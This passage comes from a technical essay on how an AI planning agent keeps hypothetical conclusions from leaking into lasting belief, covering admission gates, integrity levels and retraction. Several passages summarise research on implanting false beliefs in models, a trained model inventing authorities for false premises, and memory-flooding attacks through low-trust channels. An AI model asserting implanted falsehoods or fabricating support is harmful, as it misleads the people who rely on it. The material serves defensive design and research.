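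A company could label the simulated sessions as simulations before training on them, but this may have little effect. Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that it mattered much more whether the documents agreed with one another and directly reinforced the false claim than whether they looked credible. If a model learns little from signs that a document is reliable, it may also learn little from a heading that reads "simulation" above fifty lines about closed bridges. This is an inference, since the study tested credibility rather than explicit labels.

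These results depend on what counts as belief. Slocum and colleagues look for three signs of it. If a planner trained on the false claim that the bridge closes every Tuesday believes it, the planner should use the claim in related tasks, such as estimating how much fuel the vans need in a month. It should also keep asserting the claim when someone challenges it, and its internal activity for the claim should resemble its activity for genuine knowledge.

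*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained to believe a claim may not actually believe it. The model may be playing a role, or may act on the claim in some contexts but not others. Testing whether an implanted belief is real is about as hard as testing any other belief the model might have.

### Training away the mention of a source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, deliberately tried to make a model lose track of a premise's status. They wanted a single model that would believe any false claim placed in a marked field of its prompt, which would be useful for safety tests. Before training, their main model, Qwen3-8B, sometimes went along with such a claim, but it nearly always added that the claim came from the prompt. A planner should handle an assumption this way, but Sutradhar and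 Roger counted it as a failure because they wanted the model to assert the claim as its own knowledge.

Researchers trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a marked field, and tested it on claims it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the original model acted on the claim 9 per cent of the time without mentioning the prompt. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and to 86 per cent after training on 10,000. In some answers, the trained model invented authorities to support the claim and dismissed the truth as outdated.

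Another test used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words came up more often for false claims than for true ones. In the trained model, they came up about as often for false claims in the marked field as for true ones. The trained model's belief was still shallower than the kind ordinary synthetic document training produces, because the model gave it up more often when a user pushed back.

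In a further stage, they rewarded the model for using the claim without naming its source, and it named the source less often. They acknowledge that this makes the main measure less trustworthy, since a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without any change in what it believes. Whether its beliefs changed hardly matters for a planner, because readers may take a closure for a fact if the planner no longer mentions that it came from the prompt.

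The same experiments suggest a way to limit the damage from training on false documents. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various things, including invented ones such as a river called the Ondari, were real or fictional. Models trained in the ordinary way on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. The model that always saw the claim in the marked field before each document kept most of this ability. Stating the premise first may have taught it that the document held only under that premise. But its training also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers, to stop it from changing in other ways, so the marked field may not fully explain the result.

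### A false answer and a false decision

Asking a trained model about a false claim doesn't reliably show how the claim affects its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matching copies on the true versions. They then used the models in a game where a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each of the form "is the capital one of these four cities?", and picks the card that best fits the answers.

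When Tian and Rizoiu questioned the model Gemma 2 9B directly, it preferred the false capital 98.6 per cent of the time. In the game, its answers led to the false capital only 13.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for the copy trained on the truth. But the share of correct picks fell from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent. Many of the new errors were cities unrelated to the false statement, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

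Part of the gap between the direct question and the game comes from the game's design, since the program can still find the right card if one answer is wrong. But the smallest model also showed a gap on single questions. It always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but favoured the false side only 42 per cent of the time on questions that separated the true capital from the false one.

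The reverse also happened in another small model, trained on half as many false statements. When asked directly, it still preferred the true capital for some countries, but those countries accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one. A developer who checked only the direct answers would have missed these changes. Later training on the truth restored the facts but did not correct the decisions.

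Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges of deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. The researchers trained one set of models on the posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text, then asked each set for 36 summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

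| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Most of the 15 answers came from prompts that never mentioned arson. Models also kept repeating the story of the arrests after they stopped giving the inflated number. When the researchers kept the misleading wording but corrected the figure to 24, the models still learned to claim that arrests had been made.

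The corrected posts did far less harm. Their results differed slightly from those of neutral text, but with 36 answers in each group that difference means little. These posts told a different story, with the right number and the right legal terms, instead of putting a warning above the false one. The closest equivalent for the planner's training data would be to write every simulated arrival in the separate "run 42 returned" format.

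## Admitting a conclusion to lasting belief on separate evidence

At 10:50 a mechanic records in the garage's log that truck 2 is repaired. Until then the planner had only supposed C, "truck 2 is repaired by 11:00", to see what an earlier departure would achieve. The log entry gives it a reason to believe C that did not come from any of its what-if runs.

A truth maintenance system needs no special mechanism to admit C to lasting belief. The reasoner reports that the log entry, which counts as a premise, justifies C. C's label was {{C}}, and this justification adds the empty set. Every other set contains the empty set, so the minimal label is {{}}. The system then updates the labels of everything the planner derived from C.

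| Statement | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 2 is repaired by 11:00 | {{C}} | {{}} |
| Order 17 can arrive by 13:00 | {{B}, {C}} | {{}} |
| Changing the departure time would save the delivery | {{A, C}} | {{A}} |

Order 17 can now arrive on time whether or not the bridge closes, so the planner no longer needs B either. Only the last statement still depends on an assumption. If the planner has also named D, the assumption that the south road is passable, the label in the middle row becomes {{B}, {D}} instead of {{}}, because the truck's repair is no evidence about the road.

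### The steps of an admission gate

The planner should write C to its authoritative store only after C passes an admission gate. The table compares C with the conclusion that leaked in the first section.

| Step | "Truck 2 is repaired" | "Order 17 will be late" |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Truck 2 was repaired by 10:50 today | Order 17 will arrive after 13:00 today |
| Dependencies | The garage's log entry | The closure, which the planner only supposed |
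| Required evidence | An entry stating that the work is finished | A closure notice or a driver's report |
| Authority to approve | A fixed rule that accepts the garage's entries about trucks | The dispatcher, because a customer will get a message |
| Write | The claim, with its time and source | Nothing, though the planner may keep the conditional |
| Audit record | The entry, the rule and the time of the decision | The refusal and the missing evidence |

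The candidate has to be stated exactly because evidence often supports a slightly different claim. If the garage's calendar lists truck 2 as due at 11:00, the planner has evidence that the repair is planned, but not that it has been done.

Evidence counts as separate if its content doesn't depend on what the planner supposed. The planner may have phoned the garage because of the supposition, but the mechanic's answer depends on the truck. The derivation of "order 17 will be late" fails this test because it would have come out the same even if the bridge had stayed open.

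### Integrity levels, certified procedures and endorsement

Military computer systems in the 1970s had rules to stop secrets from flowing to people without clearance. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to stop unreliable data from flowing into reliable data. He gave every program and piece of data an *integrity level*. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. If the store of lasting beliefs has a high level and what-if runs have a low one, a run can't write to the store, and the program that maintains the store can't read a run's results.

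Biba also described a looser policy, the *low-water mark*. A program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least reliable thing it has read. The planner could look at run 42, but it couldn't write to the store for the rest of the session. This protects the store even if the planner doesn't track which conclusions used the run. It also stops the planner from recording the repair of truck 2 if it reads the log after the run. Labels are used because a level can't show that one conclusion depends on A and another doesn't.

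Neither policy lets data move up a level, so neither works for ordinary businesses, which have to accept figures that clerks type in. To address this, David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) divides data into *constrained* items, whose integrity the system protects, and *unconstrained* items, such as keyboard input. Only certified procedures may change constrained items, and they must either turn any unconstrained input they take into a valid constrained item or reject it.

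Clark and Wilson's other rules cover the later steps of the gate. Each user may run only certain procedures on certain data. Every procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did. A company should also divide tasks so that no one person orders goods, records their arrival and authorizes the payment, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.

Some programming languages apply the same ideas to individual values. In Jif, an extension of Java, the compiler rejects a program if low-integrity data can affect high-integrity data. *Endorsement* is an explicit instruction that overrides this by raising a value's integrity level. A reviewer can search the code for endorsements and read the check before each one, but the compiler can't determine whether the check is adequate. If the check tested only whether "order 17 will be late" names a real order and a permitted status, it would let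 the leak through.

These languages also catch a less obvious kind of leak. Suppose the planner's code contains the rule "if the run ends in a late arrival, set the order's status to late". The word "late" comes from trusted code, but the run determines whether the program writes it, so the compiler treats the new status as dependent on the run.

### Roles that a record keeps

In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) apply similar rules to a language-model agent's memory. Their Continuity Kernel determined which version of the store is current. The paper's design determines what the agent may claim from that store, and it gives every record one of nine roles, which fall into three groups.

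| Group | Roles | Example from the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | The garage reported that truck 2 is repaired |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation, interpretation of memory, recorded belief | Order 17 can leave at 11:15 |
| Unverified | Model's prior knowledge, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | The bridge is closed from 12:00 |

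*Promotion* creates a new record with its own role and a list of everything it depends on, and existing records never change roles. Material from a model's general knowledge can be promoted to a hypothesis without further checks. An attributed report can be promoted to an interpretation only if its dependencies pass a check defined by the system's policy. No record that depends on anything unverified can be promoted to an observed event or an attributed report. So when the garage logs the repair, the planner's hypothesis stays a hypothesis, and the system adds a new belief that depends on the log entry.

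Observations and reports also have their own entry requirements. For an observation, the gate checks the device, the data's route, the content and the timestamp. An authenticated message can support only a report. If a driver writes that the bridge is closed, the planner can record that she reported a closure, but not that it observed one itself.

The ban on turning hypotheses into observations covers only observed events and reports, so it would not have stopped the leak in the first section, where the planner saved "order 17 will be late" as a belief. Whoever writes the policy decides whether a recorded belief may depend on a hypothesis. A planner needs a stricter rule that allows this only if the belief is worded as conditional on that hypothesis.

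A policy may also require several independent sources. He and Yu trace each record back to its *source roots*, the items that depend on nothing else in the store. Two records are independent if each has at least one root that the policy recognizes and they share no roots. A news page, a customer's email and a dispatcher's note that all repeat one traffic alert count as a single source.

Suppose such an alert appears on 80 per cent of afternoons when the bridge is closed and 5 per cent of afternoons when it is open. The prior probability of a closure is 13.5 per cent, and one alert raises it to 71 per cent. A planner that treated the three copies as independent alerts would calculate 99.8 per cent.

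This definition is only as reliable as the records it uses. If two drivers hear the same radio bulletin and each reports a closure without mentioning the bulletin, the store contains two roots and the planner wrongly counts two sources. The gate could prompt each driver for the source of her report.

He and Yu tested a program that follows their rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, the agent was about to state something it should not state without qualification, and the other five were sound statements included for comparison. One of the 19 was a simulation result presented as an observation.

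| Rule | Unsafe statements released without qualification | Sound statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check the source tag on each record | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| He and Yu's rules | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The perfect score means the program does what its designers intended in cases they thought of. The test used no language model and supplied the cases as structured data, so it didn't check whether software could extract claims from ordinary sentences. The program also lacked the entry checks for observations and reports. The poor result for source tags is more informative because it comes from cases that a tag can't handle, such as expired permissions and several records with one root.

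### How much weight a source deserves

A gate that accepts or rejects whole claims works for a garage log, but when sources vary in how reliable they are, the gate needs a rule for weighing them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. Each new report has a reliability r between 0 and 1, and Nous updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

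One way to estimate r is from the wording, since people tend to hedge when they are unsure. Anyone who writes a report can choose its wording, however. When Singh phrased false claims in an authoritative style, the software gave them an average reliability of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged ones. Nous therefore sets

r = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

A message from a trusted channel gets less weight if it is hesitant, but confidence adds no weight to a message from an untrusted channel. This rule resembles Biba's low-water mark because the weakest element sets the level.

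In Singh's flooding test, four trusted reports first established a true belief. An attacker then sent false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. The table shows how often the attacker changed the belief, with 400 trials per cell.

| Memory | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the latest report | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
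| Trusts the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uses the minimum rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row follows from how reports change the odds. If a fact has two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of what it states by r / (1 − r). When r is 0.2, this factor is one quarter, so every false report makes the true value more likely. When r is 0.5, reports have no effect, and above that enough of them can overturn any belief. Singh likewise found that the defense holds against any volume of reports when r is at most 0.5 and fails when r is above about 0.55.

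It also means that Nous treats a report from a distrusted source as evidence that the report is false. If a stranger posts that the bridge is closed, a planner with r at 0.2 lowers the probability of a closure from 13.5 to about 4 per cent. That makes sense for a source that usually lies, but not for one whose reliability is unknown. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent. A planner could give unknown sources a value of 0.5 instead. A flood of reports would still fail to raise the probability of a closure, and a true report would neither help nor do harm.

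The defense fails if false content passes through a trusted channel. If a trusted tool reads a web page and repeats what it found, the report gets the tool's trust level, and the attack succeeds every time. Lowering the report's trust level to that of the web page brings the success rate back to zero, but the software then has to track where every part of the tool's output came from. Singh did not build that tracking for a working system. His simulation fixed the trust levels in advance, so the results show how the rule behaves when the right trust levels are already known.

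### A model that agrees with itself

Many agents have no second source to consult, so designers ask the language model to check its own notes. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly a source text supports a proposed note, and admits the note if the average is at least 0.7.

They tested it on three sets of notes, half of which were false. Two sets came from real long-running conversations in which they had changed single details, such as the country someone had moved from. The third consisted of short synthetic texts. The counts below follow from the rates they report for their main model, Qwen2.5-32B.

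| Test | True notes admitted | False notes admitted | False share of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation set | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Second conversation set | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |
| Synthetic texts | all 1,000 | about 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |

The gate filters out some errors, since admitting notes at random left the false share between 47 and 50 per cent. But it let through 30 per cent of the false notes in the first conversation set and 54 per cent in the second, even though the agent's memory already held the true version of each. In the first set it also rejected 42 per cent of the true notes, mostly because the conversations only implied them or spread them over many turns. Three other models ranged from somewhat worse to considerably better, and the best left a false share of about 19 per cent in the first set.

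Whether a model's agreement with itself is separate evidence depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a model misreads one text in ten. If its errors are random, a majority of five readings is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If it always misreads the same texts, the majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. Zhang and Li's measurements on the synthetic texts are closer to the second case. Taking ten readings instead of one lowered the false share only from 6.9 to 5.6 per cent with Qwen, and made no difference with Llama 3.3 70B.

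Five readings of a closure notice, even perfect ones, would add no evidence about the bridge beyond the notice itself, so they would all repeat any mistake in it. Zhang and Li accept that consistency is a proxy for correctness and can't replace checking the facts.

The check may test the wrong thing when a conclusion is hypothetical. The transcript of the planner's what-if session derives "order 17 will be late" step by step. A model asked whether the transcript supports this sentence might answer yes five times out of five, unless it accounts for the supposition at the start of the derivation. Zhang and Li planted altered details, not suppositions, so how often this would happen is unknown.

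### From a hypothesis to a working rule

Agents can also look for evidence themselves. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe an agent that learns how its environment works by testing hypotheses. A hypothesis has the form

condition and action ⇒ observable result

Suppose the planner expects the south route to take 65 minutes, but a van takes 80 on a day when the bridge is closed. The planner might hypothesize that the south route takes about 80 minutes whenever the bridge is closed. It can also keep rival explanations, such as roadworks, until data from later trips can distinguish between them.

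A new hypothesis has no authority, which means that it can't change a prediction or a plan. It can justify an experiment. Every test result goes into an *evidence ledger*, a list to which the program can add entries but in which it can't change any. Before an experiment starts, the program fixes which results would count for the hypothesis and which against it. A hypothesis becomes a rule when

- supporting results come from at least two separate episodes,
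- they involve at least two different objects, and
- at least one of them does not result from a decision that the hypothesis itself influenced.

The event that suggested a hypothesis can never give it authority on its own. The last condition excludes self-fulfilling predictions. If the planner expects order 17 to be late, moves it to the back of the loading queue and then finds that it is late, the delay is not evidence about the bridge. Wang and colleagues also count several readings from one experiment as a single test. Ordinary program code, not the language model, determines what counts as evidence.

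A rule can lose its authority when the program finds counterexamples. The program first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence covers. If too little evidence remains, the program no longer lets the rule influence plans.

In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug. While handling bread, it had formed the rule that it must hold an object and stand at the open fridge to cool it, and it had later confirmed the rule with lettuce. It walked to the fridge and finished in ten decisions. A version that could not use learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen and used up its 50 decisions without finishing.

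For agents that kept no other memory of earlier tasks, the learned rules raised the success rate over 134 such tasks from 42.5 to 66.4 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8 to 76.1 per cent with GPT-5.4. The comparison covers the whole system, so the admission conditions may account for only part of the gain. A different experiment bears more directly on those conditions. In a game with hidden rules, an agent that could not run experiments did no better than one without learned rules, because it never gathered enough independent support to admit the crucial hypotheses.

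### Simulations as evidence in science

Scientists and engineers believe many things because of simulations. For example, meteorologists forecast rain by running a model of the atmosphere, and people reasonably take umbrellas. A gate that never accepted simulated results as support for a belief would have to reject these forecasts.

Claus Beisbart and John Norton argued in 2012 that Monte Carlo simulations, which use random sampling, are inferences and not experiments. On this view, a simulation's result follows from its assumptions and is exactly as well supported as they are. If M stands for "the model is accurate enough for this question" and I for "the inputs are correct", the result has the label {{M, I}}. The gate can admit the result as a belief only if there is evidence for both M and I.

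Meteorologists have that evidence because they compare their forecasts with the weather every day and start each run from measurements. The planner's simulator might have an equally good record, which would support M, but run 42 started from a closure that the planner had only supposed, so nothing supports I.

If a closure notice arrives, the same run becomes usable. Suppose the simulator has predicted arrivals to within ten minutes on 95 per cent of comparable trips, and such notices are right 99 per cent of the time. Adding the two chances of error, as in Qu's bound for plans, gives a probability of at least 94 per cent that the van arrives within ten minutes of 13:20. The trips have to be comparable because checking the simulator only on days when the bridge is open doesn't test how well it predicts diverted traffic.

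The inputs can also be frequencies instead of observations. Suppose the bridge closes on 13.5 per cent of afternoons, and the planner closes it in the same share of a thousand simulated afternoons. The planner can then admit the resulting chance that a 12:15 departure will be late. No run describes the actual afternoon, but the planner has evidence for the mixture. This answers the objection without weakening the gate, because the evidence for M and I is separate from the run.

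### What strict gates throw away

A gate that rejects everything keeps out every falsehood, but it also keeps out every sound note. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) measured how many sound notes real gates reject. They checked 400 notes that memory software had written about long conversations, first against the passages each note cited and then against the wider conversation up to that point. They could settle 391 cases, and found 313 notes supported and 78 unsupported.

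For 112 of the 313 sound notes, the cited passages were not enough and the missing support was elsewhere in the history. A gate that checked only the cited passages would have rejected these notes, 36 per cent of the sound ones, even if it judged every passage perfectly. Searching the history avoids many of these rejections, but language models were still not good at rejecting unsupported notes.

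| Model | Evidence | Sound notes admitted | Unsupported notes admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Citations only | 90.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | Wider history | 90.1% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Citations only | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wider history | 97.1% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Citations only | 94.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wider history | 97.4% | 89.7% |

With Gemma and Llama, the gate accepted more notes of both kinds when it was given the wider history. An unsupported note often combines facts that are each true, and a longer history contains more true facts that seem to fit. One conversation mentioned that a woman hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, that her friends were supportive. The software wrote that she was building the academy with their support, stating her hope as a fact.

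Adding more detailed checks to make a gate more careful may cause it to reject nearly everything. Liu and Zhao gave each model sound notes and added four further requirements, all of which they knew were met. Qwen still admitted 98 per cent of the notes, but Llama's rate fell from 97.4 to 35.5 per cent and Gemma's from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent, although the notes and the evidence had not changed.

Removing a sound note that a question required raised the failure rate by 92.8 to 99.5 percentage points, about as much as replacing it with a distorted version. For the planner, though, a missing note is often less harmful than a false one. It can phone the garage if it knows that the record of truck 2's repair is missing, but a false record of a closure gives it no reason to phone anyone.

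A system can also reject a note without deleting the evidence. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the full conversation in a log that nobody can edit and link every summary to the pages it was drawn from. Their agent answers from the summaries when it can and otherwise reads the log. On one test it answered 85.1 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 75.5 per cent using summaries alone and 87.3 per cent when it always read the log, and it needed less than half as much input text as always reading the log. A planner built this way could use a strict gate and still recover a sound record that the gate had rejected.

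Checking a note only when it is first written is not enough if the software later rewrites it. Liu and Zhao followed notes through four rounds of rewriting and looked for events whose status had changed between planned, uncertain and completed. With Gemma, the share of notes with such a change rose from 16 to 78 per cent, and with Qwen from 12 to 93 per cent. Other conditions also varied between the rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. It is safer to treat each rewritten note as a new candidate for lasting belief and check it against the original evidence rather than the previous version.

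### Who may approve, and what if the source is wrong

Who should approve an entry depends on whether approval can make it true. When a dispatcher approves an 11:15 departure, her approval schedules it, so the planner can record the new time on her word. But she can't close the bridge by approving a record of its closure. For claims like that, her approval gives permission to write the entry, but admitting it still requires a notice or a report. Authority should also be limited by subject, so that the garage's entries count for trucks but not for roads.

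Clark and Wilson's separation of duties suggests that the planner should not approve its own conclusions. A fixed rule can approve routine entries, such as the garage log, and a person can approve those that lead to messages or cancelled deliveries. If she has to approve hundreds of entries a day, she will probably stop reading them, which is a reason to send her only the few that matter.

None of this helps if the mechanic repaired truck 3 but logged it as truck 2. The entry is authentic and comes from the right source, so the rule accepts it. The planner then treats "order 17 can arrive by 13:00" as free of assumptions and may turn down another truck. Requiring a second source would reduce the risk. If log entries are wrong 2 per cent of the time and the yard camera makes independent errors at the same rate, both are wrong about 0.04 per cent of the time. But if the camera's software takes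 its truck numbers from the garage log, the second source adds almost no protection.

The planner should therefore keep the log entry in its audit record even after C's label is {{}}. In He and Yu's design, someone who discovers the mistake adds a revocation to the store and leaves the old entry in place. A belief keeps its support if at least one complete chain of evidence avoids the revoked source. If the yard camera independently recorded truck 2 leaving the workshop, the planner can keep believing in the repair. If the log entry was the only evidence, C becomes an assumption again.

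## Withdrawing conclusions when an assumption fails

Suppose that at 10:30, before the garage has logged the repair of truck 2, the transport authority announces that it will close the bridge at noon. B, "the bridge stays open until 13:00", is now false. If the planner withdraws too few conclusions, it will still promise the customer a van at 12:55. If it withdraws every conclusion connected with B, it will give up on a delivery that truck 2 could make.

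An assumption-based system handles most of the withdrawal by updating its labels. {A, B} was already a nogood, and the notice now supports A without any assumption, so B alone leads to a contradiction. The system therefore removes {B} from every label.

| Statement | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| A 12:15 departure arrives at 12:55 | {{B}} | {} |
| A 12:15 departure arrives late | {{A}} | {{}} |
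| Order 17 can arrive by 13:00 | {{B}, {C}} | {{C}} |

The planner withdraws the forecast of 12:55, since nothing supports it any more. It keeps the conclusion "order 17 can arrive by 13:00" as long as assumption C, "truck 2 is repaired by 11:00", still holds. If the garage then reports that truck 2 needs a new part, C fails as well, and the planner has to withdraw that conclusion too.

The full procedure has five steps.

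1. Find every conclusion that depends on the failed item, directly or through other conclusions.
2. Check whether each one has support that doesn't use the failed item.
3. Withdraw the conclusions that have none.
4. Keep the withdrawn entries in the history, with the time and the reason.
5. Find the actions that the planner took because of those entries, and repair what it can.

The history matters because a manager may ask why, at ten o'clock, the planner promised 12:55. If the authority cancels the closure, the planner can also use the history to restore the old conclusions without deriving them again.

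Repairing a leak takes more work. Dropping A doesn't withdraw the "order 17 will be late" that the planner saved in the first section, because that sentence's label wrongly omits A. Someone first has to put A back into the sentence's justification. The system can then add A to the label of everything the planner derived from the sentence, such as "the forklift is free at 13:00". But it can't correct a conclusion that a later session drew without reporting a justification.

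### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

Sometimes the planner detects only that its conclusions contradict each other. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) bases dependency-directed backtracking on the recorded justifications. The program traces the contradiction to a set of assumptions, records that set as a nogood so that it won't try the combination again, and withdraws one of the assumptions.

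Suppose the planner chooses the north route for order 17, then one of three trucks for order 22, then one of four drivers for order 30. It then finds that the north route conflicts with the closure notice. A program that always undoes its latest choice would try all twelve combinations of truck and driver before changing the route. The justifications show that the conflict involves only the route, so the planner can change the route at once.

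A nogood shows that at least one of its assumptions is wrong, but not which one. This doesn't matter much when the assumptions are the planner's own choices, because it can change any of them, but it matters more when they describe the world. Suppose the forecast of 12:55 depended on an open bridge and on normal traffic, and the van arrives at 13:20. The planner shouldn't record that the bridge closed just because it withdrew the open-bridge assumption first. It needs separate evidence, such as the driver's account.

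### Deleting and rederiving

Database programmers have a similar problem when a stored query answer depends on a row that someone later deletes. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) describes two ways to update such answers without recomputing all of them.

One way to decide whether to withdraw a conclusion is to count its derivations. "Order 17 can arrive by 13:00" has three derivations, two of which use the north route. When assumption B fails, the program removes those two, so the count falls to one and the conclusion stays. If C fails too, the count reaches zero and the program deletes the conclusion.

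Counting can go wrong when conclusions support each other in a circle, as "order 17 is late" and "the customer expects a delay" did earlier. Suppose a driver's report also supports the first statement, giving it a count of two. If the driver withdraws her report, the count falls to one and never reaches zero, although nothing outside the circle supports either statement.

*Delete and rederive* avoids this. The program first deletes everything that depends on the withdrawn item, even if it may have other support. It then restores the conclusions it can still derive from what remains. It deletes both statements about the delay and restores neither. When B fails, the program also deletes "order 17 can arrive by 13:00", but restores it because it can be derived from the 11:15 departure on the south route. The store lacks a sound conclusion between the two steps, so nobody should read it until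 both are complete.

The method relies on the same premises leading to the same conclusion each time. This is normally true of a database query, but may not be of a language model.

### Telling a model that a premise has failed

People often keep a conclusion after losing the evidence for it, and language models can make a similar mistake with plans. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) tested whether models suspend the right actions when a premise fails. Each scenario lists prepared actions, the premises each one needs, and the rules to follow. The model then receives events, such as a correction to the evidence or the loss of a permission. After each event, it chooses one of eight options for every action, such as proceed, check, withdraw or resume.

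The main test used 350 scenarios, three models and three prompts, for a total of 3,150 episodes. *Withdrawal recall* is the share of newly blocked actions that the model withdrew, and it never exceeded 0.06. The table totals the counts for one prompt, under which the models should have withdrawn 754 actions.

| Model | Correct withdrawals | Wrong withdrawals | Episodes with a forbidden attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
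| Qwen2.5 3B | 33 | 39 | 78–95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 | 5 | 31–50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 83–93% |

Qwen2.5 7B broke the rules less often mainly because it more often chose to check or decline an action, but it also completed less useful work. Only one of the 3,150 episodes fully matched the reference answers. A full match requires every decision and every report of an illegitimate event, such as a forged permission, to be correct. Under the prompt in the table, the models got 45 to 63 per cent of individual decisions right.

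All three models are small and date from 2024, so the results don't show how current large models would perform. A limit on reply length may also have caused some errors. However, the models had every link they needed, and an ordinary program computed the reference answers from the same links.

Training helped, but the choice of examples seemed to matter. Abouzahra trained the smallest model on about 12,000 decisions, and its recall rose to between 0.63 and 0.86. A version trained without examples of actions that still had another route wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 such actions, while a version trained with those examples made no mistakes of this kind. Abouzahra trained only one model each way, so chance may explain some of the difference. Both versions stopped reporting forged permissions altogether.

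### Who supplies the links

If code can work out what depends on a failed premise, a language model is needed only to interpret the new evidence. In *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model decides which stored memory the new evidence replaces, and ordinary code follows the links from that memory. The replaced memory becomes *superseded*, a claim it supports becomes *needs verification*, and a decision that used the claim becomes *historical only*. Everything else stays *active*, and the system keeps the original text of every memory.

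They tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 small cases, and it answered 99 per cent correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the best alternative. Keeping the original text helped PACMI answer every question about the past correctly, whereas a system that rewrote old memories got only 42 per cent of them right.

The benefit of following the links is less certain. Without that step, errors rose from 3 to 11 in 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model nearly always received the new evidence anyway.

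Human annotators had supplied the links, which the competing systems did not receive. Every case also used the same chain of two links, so no test included a conclusion with two separate supports. PACMI's procedure doesn't check for a second support, so when B failed, it would mark "order 17 can arrive by 13:00" as needing verification even if the garage had already confirmed C. The planner would then make an unnecessary phone call but wouldn't lose the delivery.

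He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, describe a program that records what each claim in a conversation depends on. When someone retracts a claim, the program follows the links backward, and they prove that this finds exactly the claims with a recorded path to the retracted one. In 64 test cases with correct links, the program found the right set every time, while following only a single link found it in 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain, and 61 when given the whole file of about 51,000 tokens.

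The proof does not show whether the links are correct. A language model has to read each remark and decide whether it reports an observation, proposes a hypothesis, revises an earlier claim or does something else. He and colleagues tested this on a scripted conversation in which engineers trace a fault. Claude Sonnet 4, with the most helpful prompt, labelled 63 per cent of the turns exactly right. A retraction is most likely to depend on the four turns where the status of a claim or the range of possibilities changed. On those turns, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50 per cent.

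Models did much better when the text stated changes plainly. In a benchmark of explicit edits, GPT-4o recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that required one. These results probably carry over to a planner that reads closure notices in a fixed format, but not to one that reads dispatchers' chat.

The map also treats every recorded support as necessary. If the planner listed both B and C under "order 17 can arrive by 13:00", the program would reject that conclusion if B failed, even if C still held. To avoid this, the planner would need separate records for the north and south routes, each with its own support.

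### Checking a model's receipts

Agents can also write down the links themselves. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude Sonnet build a network of medical knowledge from 300 abstracts of cancer studies, 61 of them from retracted studies. For each item it created, the model listed alternative sets of source statements, claiming that each set was enough to support the item by itself. Choudhary calls this list a *receipt*, which has the same form as one of de Kleer's labels. When a source is removed, an item is kept if at least one of its sets contains nothing from that source.

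When a source is retracted, ordinary systems delete only the facts they took directly from it. In this network, that reduced the share of searches returning invalid material only from 32.2 to 28.0 per cent, because most of the invalid material was conclusions drawn from those facts.

To test the receipts, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. An item counted as alive if at least four answers were yes and as dead if at most one was. The table covers two kinds of deletion, one of the retracted papers and the other of every statement that used a particular type of relation. A *merge* is a decision that two names refer to the same thing.

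| Item and receipt | Agreement, retracted papers | Agreement, removed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 68% | 85% |
| Summaries, one list for the whole text | 33% | 36% |
| Summaries, one list for each sentence | 100% | 88% |

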